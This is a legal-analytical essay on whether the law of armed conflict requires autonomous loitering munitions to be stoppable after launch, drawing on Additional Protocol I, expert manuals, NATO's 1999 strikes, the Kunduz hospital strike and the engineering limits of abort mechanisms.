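Marco Sassòli, another specialist in the law of armed conflict, accepts that the rules address people but allows those people to be far from the attack in time and place. According to Sari, Sassòli requires them to define the parameters within which the machine attacks and to make sure it has the information it needs to apply them. This is a plausible middle position, and it explains why a judgement made at launch can sometimes be enough. But the information condition is demanding. If a strike is lawful only while a village is empty, the machine needs information about whether it is empty, or the attacker needs good reason to expect it to stay that way.

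Sari's own view is similar. He argues that the duty of verification is not reserved to humans, and that a weapon can apply the rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is too low. That works only if the software's confidence relates to whether the attack is still lawful. A munition may identify a certain type of radar with 99% confidence and have no basis for assessing that.

Sari also accepts that if people can verify a target more reliably than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. Amoroso, as Sari reads him, would require human involvement in every case. Sari makes an exception where the military disadvantage of waiting for a person would far outweigh the added protection for civilians. For example, a radar might transmit for only 30 seconds, too briefly for a person to check its surroundings. But this would not excuse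 the attacker from monitoring the area during the hours before the radar came on. If a drone was available to watch the villages and the munition could receive orders, someone could have kept the launch-time judgement up to date without delaying the strike.

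## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I applies when a judgement made at launch turns out to be wrong. It begins "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that" the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attacker should now expect excessive harm to civilians. Special protection covers hospitals and medical vehicles, including the enemy army's own, so a munition searching for a certain type of army lorry could dive on an ambulance built on the same chassis. In the opening case, only the third ground applies, because of the displaced people beside the radar.

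Other changes do not trigger the duty to cancel or suspend. If a remotely piloted drone becomes available an hour after the autonomous weapon is launched, a person could use the drone to choose a safer moment to strike, but its availability is not one of the three problems that trigger the duty. The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) might still oblige the officer to use the drone.

### Who has to act

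The duties of verification, choice of weapon and proportionality in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen recounts that when states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland complained that this phrase was ambiguous and could burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden had similar worries. Most delegations nevertheless wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make decisions on which civilians' lives depend.

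The clause on cancelling or suspending an attack does not specify who must do so, so it can bind anyone in a position to notice a reason to stop, such as a pilot on the approach or an observer directing artillery fire. The lack of a specified person fits the 1973 commentary that Sari cites, which gave separate duties to those who plan an attack and those who launch it.

The drafters relied on a second person who would arrive later and see more. A munition that searches alone, such as the Harpy, removes that person from the attack, because after the crew launches it, nobody approaches the target.

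When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Rule 19 in the ICRC's study of customary law places the duty on each party to the conflict. The difference matters if, for example, an analyst at headquarters sees buses arriving on a drone's video feed but has no authority over the munition, while the officer who launched it has the authority but no video. On the British reading, the analyst has no duty to stop the attack, and the officer does not know there is a reason to. Under Rule 19, the army as a whole must do what it feasibly can to stop the attack, which includes passing the analyst's information to the officer.

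The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, supports the broader reading. In the passages he quotes, people who did not plan an attack must still take appropriate steps if they learn that its target is protected, and anyone monitoring a target must report material changes as soon as possible.

### Cancelling and suspending

Cancelling an attack means calling it off, and suspending it means pausing it until someone has settled a doubt about it. NATO's attack on a road near Djakovica in Kosovo on 14 April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, shows how a suspension can work. A committee later reviewed the attack for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Several aircraft bombed vehicles that their pilots took for a military convoy. Many of the people on the road were refugees, and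 about 70 to 75 people died. The first bomb fell at around 11.10. At about 12.40 someone raised a doubt about the target, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 13.00 an order suspended the attacks until the crews could verify the target.

The committee concluded that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. But according to its own timeline, about 20 minutes passed between the doubt and the order to stop, and one aircraft may have dropped bombs after the doubt arose. The suspension still worked, because the crews could talk to their commanders by radio and the attack consisted of many separate bombs, so they could hold back those they had not yet dropped.

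A Harpy has only one warhead, so an officer who wanted to suspend its attack would have to signal the munition itself to keep circling instead of diving. The Harpy's automatic abort has a similar physical effect, but none of the three problems in Article 57(2)(b) triggers it.

### How a problem becomes apparent

The word "apparent" suggests that the problem must be fairly plain, not merely possible. Other rules lower that threshold. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that people and normally civilian objects are civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that doubt bars an attack once it would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate, and that the presumption also applies when attackers estimate civilian harm. A pilot who seriously doubts that a convoy is military should therefore hold fire, even without proof that it is civilian.

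It is harder to say whether anything can become apparent to a weapon. The *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020) is a restatement of the law by 15 experts, which Norway's defence ministry supported. It holds that the law imposes obligations on the people who make decisions about weapons, not on the weapons. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual takes the same position. In that sense, nothing becomes apparent to a weapon, even if its sensors record it.

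Taken alone, this would perversely give attackers a legal advantage for using munitions that don't share their pictures. If a munition's camera recorded a row of buses but sent the picture to nobody, the attacker could claim that no one knew about the buses.

Schmitt and Thurnher's idea of "shut-down criteria" offers a way for a weapon to cancel or suspend an attack without having to determine who is a civilian. Before launch, a person decides which sensor readings mean that the weapon must break off or ask an operator for guidance. For instance, an officer might rule out a strike if a group of more than five people is within 200 metres of a radar. When the camera detects such a group, the software carries out the officer's decision.

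Such criteria work only for problems that someone anticipated and that the sensors can detect. A Harpy's seeker could not apply the rule about groups of people. The criteria also become unreliable if the software can change during the mission. The ICRC (2026) warns that machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation can prevent the user from predicting or explaining its output. An officer who set the limit at five people would then have less reason to trust that the munition still counted people the same way.

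### Whether the weapon has to be stoppable

Attackers cannot recall an artillery shell after firing it, yet states have not treated artillery as unlawful for that reason. Horowitz and Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, describe "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch" as the essence of projectile weapons since people first threw rocks at each other. If Article 57(2)(b) allowed only weapons that someone can stop in flight, it would have outlawed much of the arsenal of the states that wrote it. This is the best argument that the duty binds an attacker only as far as stopping the attack is feasible.

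Rule 19 makes the limit explicit by requiring parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. Article 57(2)(b) does not include the word "feasible", which does appear in the preceding duties to verify targets and choose weapons. A strict reader could conclude that the drafters meant the duty to cancel or suspend to be absolute.

Even an absolute duty to cancel or suspend can be compatible with artillery if it applies to the attack as a whole and not to each shell. Suppose a battery plans to fire twenty shells over ten minutes, and a school bus appears after the third. The gunners cannot recall the third shell, but they can hold back the other seventeen. This reading does not help someone who launches a single Harpy, because that attack has no later shots to withhold.

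The manuals do not always require that a person be able to stop the weapon. Harvard's 2009 manual on air and missile warfare restates the duty to cancel or suspend an attack but, according to Dinstein and Dahl, does not cover autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher cite its commentary for the view that an autonomous weapon's sensors and targeting software should be at least comparable to those of manned or remotely piloted aircraft. A Harpy would probably fail that test wherever civilians might appear, because it cannot look at the ground as a pilot can.

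The Oslo Manual, written partly to fill the gap on autonomous weapons, states that the law does not specifically require a supervisor if a weapon can comply with the law without one. But under the manual, a supervisor who is present and sees that the weapon is clearly about to strike a civilian or a civilian object must stop it. This duty to intervene appears in the commentary, for which only a small drafting committee takes responsibility, and not in a rule that all 15 experts adopted.

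Together, these statements could give an attacker a reason not to appoint a supervisor, since the duty to intervene arises only if there is one. The manual partly avoids this result by requiring every attack to comply with the rules on precautions. If compliance depends on a supervisor, the attacker must appoint one, and that person must not have too many weapons to monitor properly.

Jensen generally defends autonomous weapons, but he writes that all of them must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence they receive from outside or develop themselves. He says reviewers should test for this capacity before a state adopts the weapon. He accepts, however, that some attacks cannot be cancelled once a missile or shell is on its way.

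Jensen does not explain why an autonomous weapon should need a capacity that a missile may lack. One possible reason is that whoever fires a missile at a chosen building has already selected the target, while a searching munition still has to find one. If Jensen is right, a Harpy would have to be able to break off a dive for a legally relevant reason, and an ability to break off for other reasons would not be enough.

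### Constant care and the choice of weapon

The opposing argument is that an attacker may commit a breach at launch by choosing a munition that nobody can monitor or stop, because that choice removes the means of performing the later duty under Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend the attack.

Part of this argument rests on the duty of constant care in Article 57(1). In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja argue that this provision is binding in its own right, not merely a preamble to the detailed rules on attacks, and that it covers all military movements and activities with a view to combat. They also adopt an International Law Association study group's description of it as a "positive and continuous obligation" to reduce risk and prevent harm. On that reading, an officer must continue to consider the risk to the farms after the munition is launched.

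Jenks and Liivoja suggest that constant care could even oblige a state to use autonomous supply vehicles if it has them and they are less likely to hit civilians than remotely piloted ones. By the same reasoning, a state that has munitions it can recall and munitions it can't would have to prefer the first kind if recall makes civilians safer. It is less clear that such a broad duty could forbid a weapon that the specific rules on attacks allow. Constant care has no precise definition, and its meaning for autonomous weapons was still disputed when the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR held regional consultations in 2024 and 2025.

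The duty to choose the least harmful feasible means gives the argument firmer support. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, call this duty the key to the controversy. They argue that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would probably cause less civilian harm, would be just as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. They do not say whether a weapon must be stoppable, but their test can be applied to the officer with two enemy radars to destroy. If a Harop with an operator would work as well as a Harpy and the operator's supervision would reduce the expected harm, the officer must use the Harop. If jamming would probably defeat the Harop, the officer may use the Harpy, as long as the expected harm is not excessive.

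They also say that using an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it operates after a person last programmed it. In their view, a link is useful for more than recalling the weapon. If intelligence reports displaced civilians in the area, for example, commanders could remotely adjust the weapon during its mission to require greater certainty before it strikes. In the opening case, such an adjustment might save the village without ending the search for the other radar.

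The choice-of-means argument is limited because it compares only the weapons an attacker has. An army that has bought only Harpys cannot choose a Harop. Jenks and Liivoja leave open whether states must develop or acquire technology that would help them comply with the law. If states have no such duty, an army could narrow its obligations in battle through what it buys in peacetime.

### The ICRC's middle position

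The ICRC holds that the duty of precaution may in some circumstances require an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not, but it does not claim that every unstoppable weapon is unlawful. It also says that autonomous weapons need to let their users monitor the situation, intervene and switch them off in time. A weapon without these features must have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that makes it harmless once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched.

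States have previously accepted weapons that nobody can recall, on the condition that the danger ends by itself. A 1907 treaty on naval mines, for example, requires free-floating mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. But states wrote a special treaty to impose this requirement, so the treaty is weak evidence that the general rules on attacks already contain it.

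The ICRC's wording leaves some doubt about whether existing law requires weapons to be stoppable. It presents stoppable design as a way "to ensure that the user can cancel or suspend an attack when required", which sounds like a consequence of existing law. Yet it also recommends a new treaty with requirements for supervision and intervention, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. The duty to prefer a stoppable weapon when one is available follows directly from the rule on choice of means, but a requirement that every weapon without a means of intervention deactivate itself is harder to find in the Protocol.

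Self-deactivation is also a poor substitute for an abort. A munition that switches itself off after six hours, or once the air raid it was protecting is over, spares people who arrive later but can still strike civilians who arrive before then. The ICRC says that such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

### What states have said

Stoppable weapons have some support among states, though how much is difficult to measure. Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025) summarised UNIDIR's consultations in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore. Officials and scholars there discussed building in fail-safe features to ensure compliance with the duty to cancel or suspend, and giving commanders specific means to stop an operation that had become unlawful. They also discussed having armed forces review the target's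 status and value throughout the mission.

Some participants went further and argued that a weapon able to find and attack individual people without any human oversight would violate the duties of constant care and precaution. Others thought that autonomous weapons raise the same legal questions as any other weapon.

The meetings had a confidentiality rule, so Afina does not say which governments supported which measures. She presents the measures as examples of possible good practice, and notes that states were generally more comfortable discussing practical measures than agreeing on how to interpret the law. The consultations are therefore better evidence that governments see a use for an abort function than that they think the law requires one.

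The same uncertainty appeared at the 2025 Geneva talks, where Austria told the United States that the notion of control is not far from existing law, citing Rule 19 and Article 57(2), according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. But Austria also said that new technology required a new concept, which implies that the existing rules do not quite cover the problem. American officials have resisted treating control as a legal requirement. In a 2019 speech quoted by Jensen, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

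### A shell, a cruise missile and a six-hour search

The competing views are easier to compare using the earlier illustration, in which a fact the attacker relied on when launching stops being true at a constant rate of 10% an hour. The chance that it is no longer true after t hours is therefore 1 − e^−0.1t. In each case below, the attacker checked that fact just before launch.

| Weapon and time to strike | Chance that the fact has changed | If the duty binds only as far as stopping is feasible | If giving up the ability to stop can be a breach |
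|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 40 seconds | 0.1% | The gunners must hold the next shell | Same result, unless a more controllable weapon was feasible and safer |
| Cruise missile, 1 hour | 10% | The attacker must divert it if it can receive orders | The attacker may have to choose a missile that can receive orders |
| Searching munition, 6 hours | 45% | Nothing more to do if nobody can reach it | The attacker may have to choose another munition or a shorter search |

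The disagreement hardly matters for the shell. Little can change in 40 seconds, so the judgement made before firing is nearly always still valid, and an observer can stop the rest of the barrage.

Because a cruise missile has a known target, the attacker can time the launch so that it reaches an office building at 5 a.m. rather than 9 a.m. Watching the building during the flight helps only if the missile can receive a new order. An attacker who has missiles that can receive new orders in flight would need a good reason to use one that can't.

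Asking only whether stopping is feasible is not enough for the six-hour search. The duty would then require less of an attacker who keeps less control, even though the chance that something has changed has risen to almost a half. The drafters included the duty because circumstances change after planning, so it would be strange if it had the least effect on the weapons that search the longest.

A six-hour search can still be lawful. Over an empty stretch of ocean, the rate of change might be close to zero, and no one may ever have a reason to cancel. Over farmland, the attacker could divide the mission into six one-hour searches and take a fresh look at the area before each launch. The chance that the fact had changed by the time of any strike would then never exceed about 10%. This could use six munitions where one might have been enough, and the attacker may have no aircraft to take the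 fresh look. Both problems count in deciding what is feasible, but an attacker who never considered a shorter search would struggle to show that it was infeasible.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, two days before the attack near Djakovica, a NATO aircraft dropped two guided bombs on a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. Both hit a passenger train, killing at least ten people and injuring at least 15. The committee that advised the ICTY's prosecutor considered the bridge a legitimate target because NATO said it was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The committee also concluded that the crew had not aimed at the train.

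The first bomb was already in flight when the train appeared. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot saw the train with less than a second to go and could no longer divert the bomb. A German analyst, Ekkehard Wenz, studied NATO's cockpit video and argued that the crew had much longer. The committee concluded that even by his estimate they probably had less than seven or eight seconds, in a fast aircraft with other tasks to perform. It did not find enough basis to investigate the first strike.

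The aircraft then circled back, and the crew aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge. The train had slid forward after the first explosion, but smoke and cloud blocked the crew's view, and the second bomb hit the train as well.

By then the crew knew they had hit a train, and they could have complied with Article 57(2)(b) by not releasing the bomb. Clark called the bridge relatively long, which might explain why the crew thought they could strike one end without hitting the train again. But Wenz put its length at 50 metres, and a train of five carriages would normally be longer than that. Whether the second strike was disproportionate depends on how many passengers the crew should have expected on the train and how badly NATO needed to destroy the bridge at that moment. It is unclear from Clark's account whether the crew realised it was a passenger train.

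The committee's members disagreed about whether the second strike involved recklessness, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Their conclusion offers limited guidance on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack because they were deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, not whether NATO states had broken Article 57(2)(b). A state can breach that rule without anyone committing a crime.

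Even so, a person had time between the two bombs to take in what had happened and decide whether to continue. An uncrewed aircraft searching for targets with several missiles and no link to its base would go on to its next target without anyone having that chance. The people below would have no more protection from later strikes than from the first, even if someone at headquarters had noticed the problem hours earlier.

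### Ignorance and the missing link

The officer's duty to stop the attack depends on a problem becoming apparent, so it does not cover changes that no feasible effort would have revealed. But not knowing about the displaced people is not always an excuse, because the ICRC holds that attackers must do everything feasible to obtain information, both before the launch and during the attack. If a reconnaissance drone was available but unused while the munition searched, the officer at least partly chose not to know.

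An attacker may also lack information because it never reached the right person, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab. Rule 19 binds the party to the conflict, so an army cannot easily use its own failure to pass on a warning as an excuse. The individual officer may still have a defence. Under the Oslo Manual, each person's responsibility depends on their role, their rank and the information available to them at the time. Negligence is likely to lead to military discipline, while gross negligence or recklessness can lead to criminal liability.

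Sometimes the officer knows about the village but cannot communicate with the munition. The law cannot reasonably require an impossible recall, so the legal question becomes whether, at launch, the officer had a feasible alternative and could reasonably expect the area to stay empty. The duty of constant care still applies after launch. The officer might be able to broadcast a warning to the village or ask another unit to shoot the munition down.

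Only unexpected jamming complicates this duty. Schmitt and Thurnher advise commanders who expect jamming, or who send weapons underwater, to treat the launch as probably their last chance to exercise judgement. An officer who expects to lose the link after ten minutes should therefore plan the rest of the search without it. If the enemy unexpectedly jams a link that had worked all week, the officer has a much better excuse for the first strike that follows. That excuse does not extend to launching the next munition on the assumption that the link will hold.

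## What it takes to stop a weapon in flight

An officer who decides to call off an attack still has to get the order to the weapon before it strikes. An abort has five steps:

1. A person or a sensor notices that the facts have changed.
2. The news reaches someone with authority over the weapon.
3. That person decides to stop the attack.
4. The command reaches the weapon.
5. The weapon responds while it can still avoid the strike.

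The abort works only if

time to notice + time to report + time to decide + time to reach the weapon + time to respond < time from the change to the strike

Suppose a munition is in contact with its operators every 30 minutes, and they need five minutes to notice a change and decide to stop the attack. They then wait an average of 15 minutes for the next contact, so their order reaches the munition 20 minutes after the change on average, and 35 minutes at worst. The munition may dive within seconds of a match, so if the radar in the village is already transmitting when the munition comes within range, no order will arrive in time.

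The officer has a better chance if the radar stays silent for a while. Suppose its crew is equally likely to switch it on at any moment, and does so after an hour on average. The chance that the strike comes before an order delayed by d minutes is then 1 − e^(−d/60). The last column averages this chance over the possible delays.

| Contact with the munition | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance that the strike comes first |
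|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8% |
| Every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 15% |
| Every 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes | 28% |
| Every hour | 35 minutes | 65 minutes | 42% |

Slow staff work can make an attack as hard to stop as a poor communications link can. If the operators took 20 minutes instead of five to notice and decide, there would be a 28% chance of the weapon striking before they could stop it, even with continuous contact.

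### Nineteen minutes at Kunduz

Twenty minutes is a realistic figure even for a crewed aircraft. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held compound about 400 metres away. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

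U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.08 a.m. | The gunship fires its first rounds |
| 2.19 | MSF's country representative has phoned an officer at a US special operations headquarters |
| 2.33 | The officer tells the operations centre that the gunship is hitting the hospital |
| 2.37 | The gunship fires its last round |
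| 2.38 | A message to cease fire goes to the aircraft |

It took 14 of the 19 minutes after the call to establish that the hospital and the target were the same building. Over the radio, a caller whose name the report withholds asked for and received the target's coordinates. Two minutes later, someone asked whether any rounds were hitting a large compound to the south, as if the hospital were somewhere else. The reply was that all the rounds were landing in and around a T-shaped building, which was the hospital. The officer who had taken MSF's call had already reported it to the operations centre, but he rang back to confirm the location before telling the centre at 2.33 that the gunship was hitting the hospital. It took another five minutes for headquarters to phone the commander on the ground and for his air controller to pass the order to the aircraft.

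US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* credits the ground commander with halting the strike at about 2.38, but by the full report's timings, the firing had already stopped. In his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, also said that the gunship had ceased firing by the time headquarters understood the mistake.

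MSF (2015) estimates that the attack lasted an hour or more. According to its log, MSF had called the Red Cross, a UN liaison officer and a contact at the Pentagon by 2.32. At 2.56 it texted the American-led mission to insist that the strikes stop, and received the reply "I'll do my best, praying for you all" three minutes later. The American timings rest on recordings from the aircraft, which are better evidence of when the guns fired than survivors' estimates. If MSF is right, the attack went on for at least 40 minutes after the first call.

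The crew could have learned of the mistake before they fired. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American commanders four days earlier, and the hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year. But the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early without the list, and a fault in flight left it unable to send video or exchange electronic messages. According to Campbell, the crew radioed the coordinates of their target to headquarters at Bagram one minute before firing. Headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

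Kunduz is an imperfect comparison for a searching weapon, because the crew had the wrong building from the start and the facts did not change during the flight. Conditions for an abort were otherwise unusually good, since the people under attack knew whom to phone, the aircraft had a working voice radio, and the attack lasted long enough for a late order to have some use. A munition with one warhead would have finished its attack 11 minutes before the first call.

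### How distance and time weaken the chain

Most radio links need a nearly clear path between the two aerials. Over flat ground, the maximum range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the aerials in metres. A control station with a ten-metre mast can reach a munition 50 kilometres away only while it is above about 80 metres. The link may therefore drop near the end of a dive, when a recall is most urgent. At 200 kilometres, the munition would have to stay above 2,000 metres, or higher still if hills block the path. A relay aircraft or a satellite can extend the link, but the enemy can attack or jam those too.

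Jamming also becomes easier as the munition flies deeper into enemy territory, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the control station is 50 kilometres from the munition and an equally powerful jammer is five kilometres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Directional aerials and rapid changes of frequency can make up some of the difference.

Sometimes the operators keep silent by choice, because an enemy who locates their transmitter can shell it. A munition that only receives could accept a recall without revealing its own position, but its operators would get no pictures from it and no confirmation that the recall had arrived. Radio hardly works underwater. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so even a simple recall signal sent by sound needs about 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, if it can still be detected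 at that distance.

People become less reliable over a long mission too. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) compares supervising a system that does very little to watching paint dry, and expects operators' attention to fade. One remedy is to condense the uneventful hours and alert the operator only when something changes. Devitt's example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that switches to remote control when it needs human help to avoid a collision. But a collision risk is fairly easy to define, whereas software may not flag a line of buses if it looks like ordinary traffic.

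Each additional weapon also takes some of the operator's time. An operator who checks 20 munitions in turn, for 30 seconds each, may not see a change for almost ten minutes. Devitt cites military writer Mick Ryan's forecast of task forces in which hundreds of people deploy several thousand robots.

A six-hour search may outlast the shift of the officer who launched it. If the replacement does not know that the launch depended on the farms being empty, they have no particular reason to act on a report of buses. Fatigue adds to the problem. At Kunduz, the American troops on the ground had been fighting for nearly five days and nights, and the investigation found that fatigue contributed to the strike.

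### Autonomy as an answer to lost links

Armed forces add autonomy to weapons largely because communication links fail, so autonomy is most useful to an attacker where an abort order is least likely to get through. In Ukraine, both sides use lock-on software to counter jamming, and the pilot may lose control for only the last few seconds of flight. With the same solution, a weapon that searches for its target can keep searching for hours after anyone was last able to recall it.

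By 2025 both sides in the war were also flying large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can keep a clear picture and call off the attack until just before impact. But the fibre can snag or break, and it often limits the drone to ten or twenty kilometres. These drones therefore suit attacks near the front line better than long searches for radars far behind it.

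### Five ways to stop a weapon

Engineers can give an attacker several ways to stop a weapon, whether or not the law requires one, but none of them covers every case.

| Means | What triggers it | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Live link with a human veto | An operator's command | Work through effective jamming, or reveal what the sensors miss |
| Scheduled contact with renewal of permission | No fresh permission arrives | Prevent a strike between contacts |
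| Diversion to a safe area | A command or a program during the approach | Move the impact far in the last second or two |
| Return or self-destruction on lost contact | The link goes dead | Help if the link works but nobody has noticed the change |
| Self-abort on a sensed condition | A reading that someone chose in advance | Respond to changes that nobody foresaw or the sensors cannot detect |

A live link is the most flexible way to stop a weapon in flight, because a person can respond to events nobody planned for. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a veto preserves human discretion only if someone directly supervises the weapon and has the time and means to intervene. They note that weeks or months can pass between activation and a strike, and few armed forces could keep a person watching for that long.

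With an ordinary veto, the weapon carries on if the link fails, whereas a weapon that needs its permission renewed stops attacking unless it receives a fresh authorisation at each contact. In the 30-minute example, renewal would prevent jamming from keeping an outdated permission in force for the rest of the flight. The longest possible delay would stay at 35 minutes, because at the next contact the weapon would either receive the recall or lose its permission.

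But requiring renewal lets the enemy end a mission by jamming communications. Suppose each contact independently has a 20% chance of failing. A six-hour search with contact every 30 minutes needs 11 renewals, and the chance that all of them succeed is only 9%. If the munition may miss one contact but not two in a row, its chance of completing the search rises to 70%, but the longest delay grows to 65 minutes. Real jamming tends to last, so missed contacts would come in clusters. A commander would still have to choose between a strict rule that often wastes the munition and a lenient one that leaves civilians at risk for longer.

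Diversion can help after a munition has begun its dive. If the munition can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, it can shift its point of impact by half that acceleration times the square of the time left. That is about 250 metres with five seconds to go, 90 metres with three and ten metres with one. By General Clark's account, the pilot at the Grdelica bridge had less than a second. The diverted warhead also has to land somewhere, and the judgement that the safe area is empty can go out of date, just as the judgement about the farms can.

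Returning to base leaves less fuel for the search. If a munition with 2.7 hours of endurance takes 65 minutes to reach its search area, it can search for 97 minutes on a one-way flight, but for only 32 minutes if it has to keep enough fuel to come back. Self-destruction requires no fuel for a return flight but may scatter debris on people below. Either response to a lost signal also needs a grace period, during which the munition could still strike, because otherwise it would abort its mission whenever it flew behind a hill and briefly lost contact.

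Self-abort needs no communication link, and it can stop an attack in time when a person could not, provided the trigger relates to the danger. A Harpy breaks off when it loses the radar signal, which is unrelated to the danger. The software can also misinterpret sensor data. Devitt describes a system that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when its sensors are pointed at cardboard cut-outs, or when fog makes it classify every vehicle as a truck. A rule to break off near civilian buses would fail in that fog because the software would classify the buses as trucks.

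Some of these gaps close if a weapon can be stopped in several ways, especially ways that fail for different reasons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about safeguards for AI systems in general. If an operator misses 30% of dangerous changes and the onboard software misses half, 15% get past both when their failures are independent. But if both rely on the same camera, smoke could make them fail together, and as many as 30% could get past. A second drone watching the village might therefore protect civilians better than more software on the munition.

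### Instructions for changes that people can foresee

Devitt proposes that commanders decide before a mission how a weapon should respond when nobody can reach it. They would record these decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. The directive would set out the permitted missions, the terrain and weather in which the weapon is reliable, the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records to keep for later review.

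Preparing the document matters as much as the document itself. Commanders, lawyers and technical experts would rehearse the mission in simulation, speeding up a slow search so that they could go through hours of it while still alert. For the radar hunt, they might work through what should happen if the link fails for ten minutes, refugees start moving along the main road or the enemy sets up decoys. An officer who took over mid-mission could also learn from the document which assumptions the launch depended on.

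Experience with advance care directives in medicine gives reason for caution. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that these directives, in use since the 1970s, have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some groups, such as patients with dementia. Illness changes quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every situation in enough depth beforehand. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to a narrow set of functions, and that the machine will not revise or depart from what the commander authorised. This addresses one weakness of the medical directives, but much of the trouble in medicine came from failing to foresee the situation, and a machine that follows its instructions exactly still has no instruction for a situation nobody foresaw.

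A directive also needs a way to control what the weapon does. Blycha and colleagues propose turning parts of a mission plan into rules that a dedicated chip checks before each manoeuvre, with or without a link. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains. The chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the rules, and the drone's authority lapses at limits set in the plan. If its commanders revoke the mission, the drone stops acting under the plan once the link returns and the revocation arrives.

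Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, so the example does not show that the method would work in an attack. Even if it did work, it would enforce only the rules that someone had written. They accept that fixed rules can omit something that turns out to matter, and that the rules then place no limit on it. If the plan for the radar hunt had no rule about people arriving in a village, the chip would allow a strike there as long as the munition was within its permitted area and time.

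## Limits on time, area and number of strikes

Even if nobody can stop a munition after launch, its users can decide beforehand how long it may search, how far it may go and how many times it may strike. These limits work without a radio link and do not depend on the munition recognising civilians. They also give some protection against unforeseen events. For example, a munition that switches itself off at noon cannot hit a family that enters the search area at one o'clock, although it could still hit a family that arrives at eleven.

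States wrote limits of this kind into a treaty on sea mines in 1907. They now disagree about whether to do the same for autonomous weapons and, if so, how strict the limits should be.

### Mines, torpedoes and submunitions

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals mainly with naval mines that explode on contact. A free-floating mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. The treaty sets no specific time limit for anchored mines that stay in place, but the warring parties undertake to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". If nobody is watching these mines any longer, the parties must also tell shipowners where the danger zones are as soon as military needs permit.

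These rules applied less widely than their wording suggests. The treaty covers a war only if every warring state has joined it, and states that did not yet have suitable mines only promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty also does not cover modern influence mines, which can react to a ship's magnetic field or noise without contact. The article still concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law on sea mines.

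The most exact figures apply on land and come from the technical annex to *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the mine treaty attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At least 90% of anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 1,000 of 10,000 mines were still live after 30 days and no more destroyed themselves, the back-up would have to disable at least 990 of them by day 120.

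The back-up to self-destruction is self-deactivation, which the Protocol defines as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. A flat battery disables the mine even if the self-destruction mechanism has jammed, so the two safeguards are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

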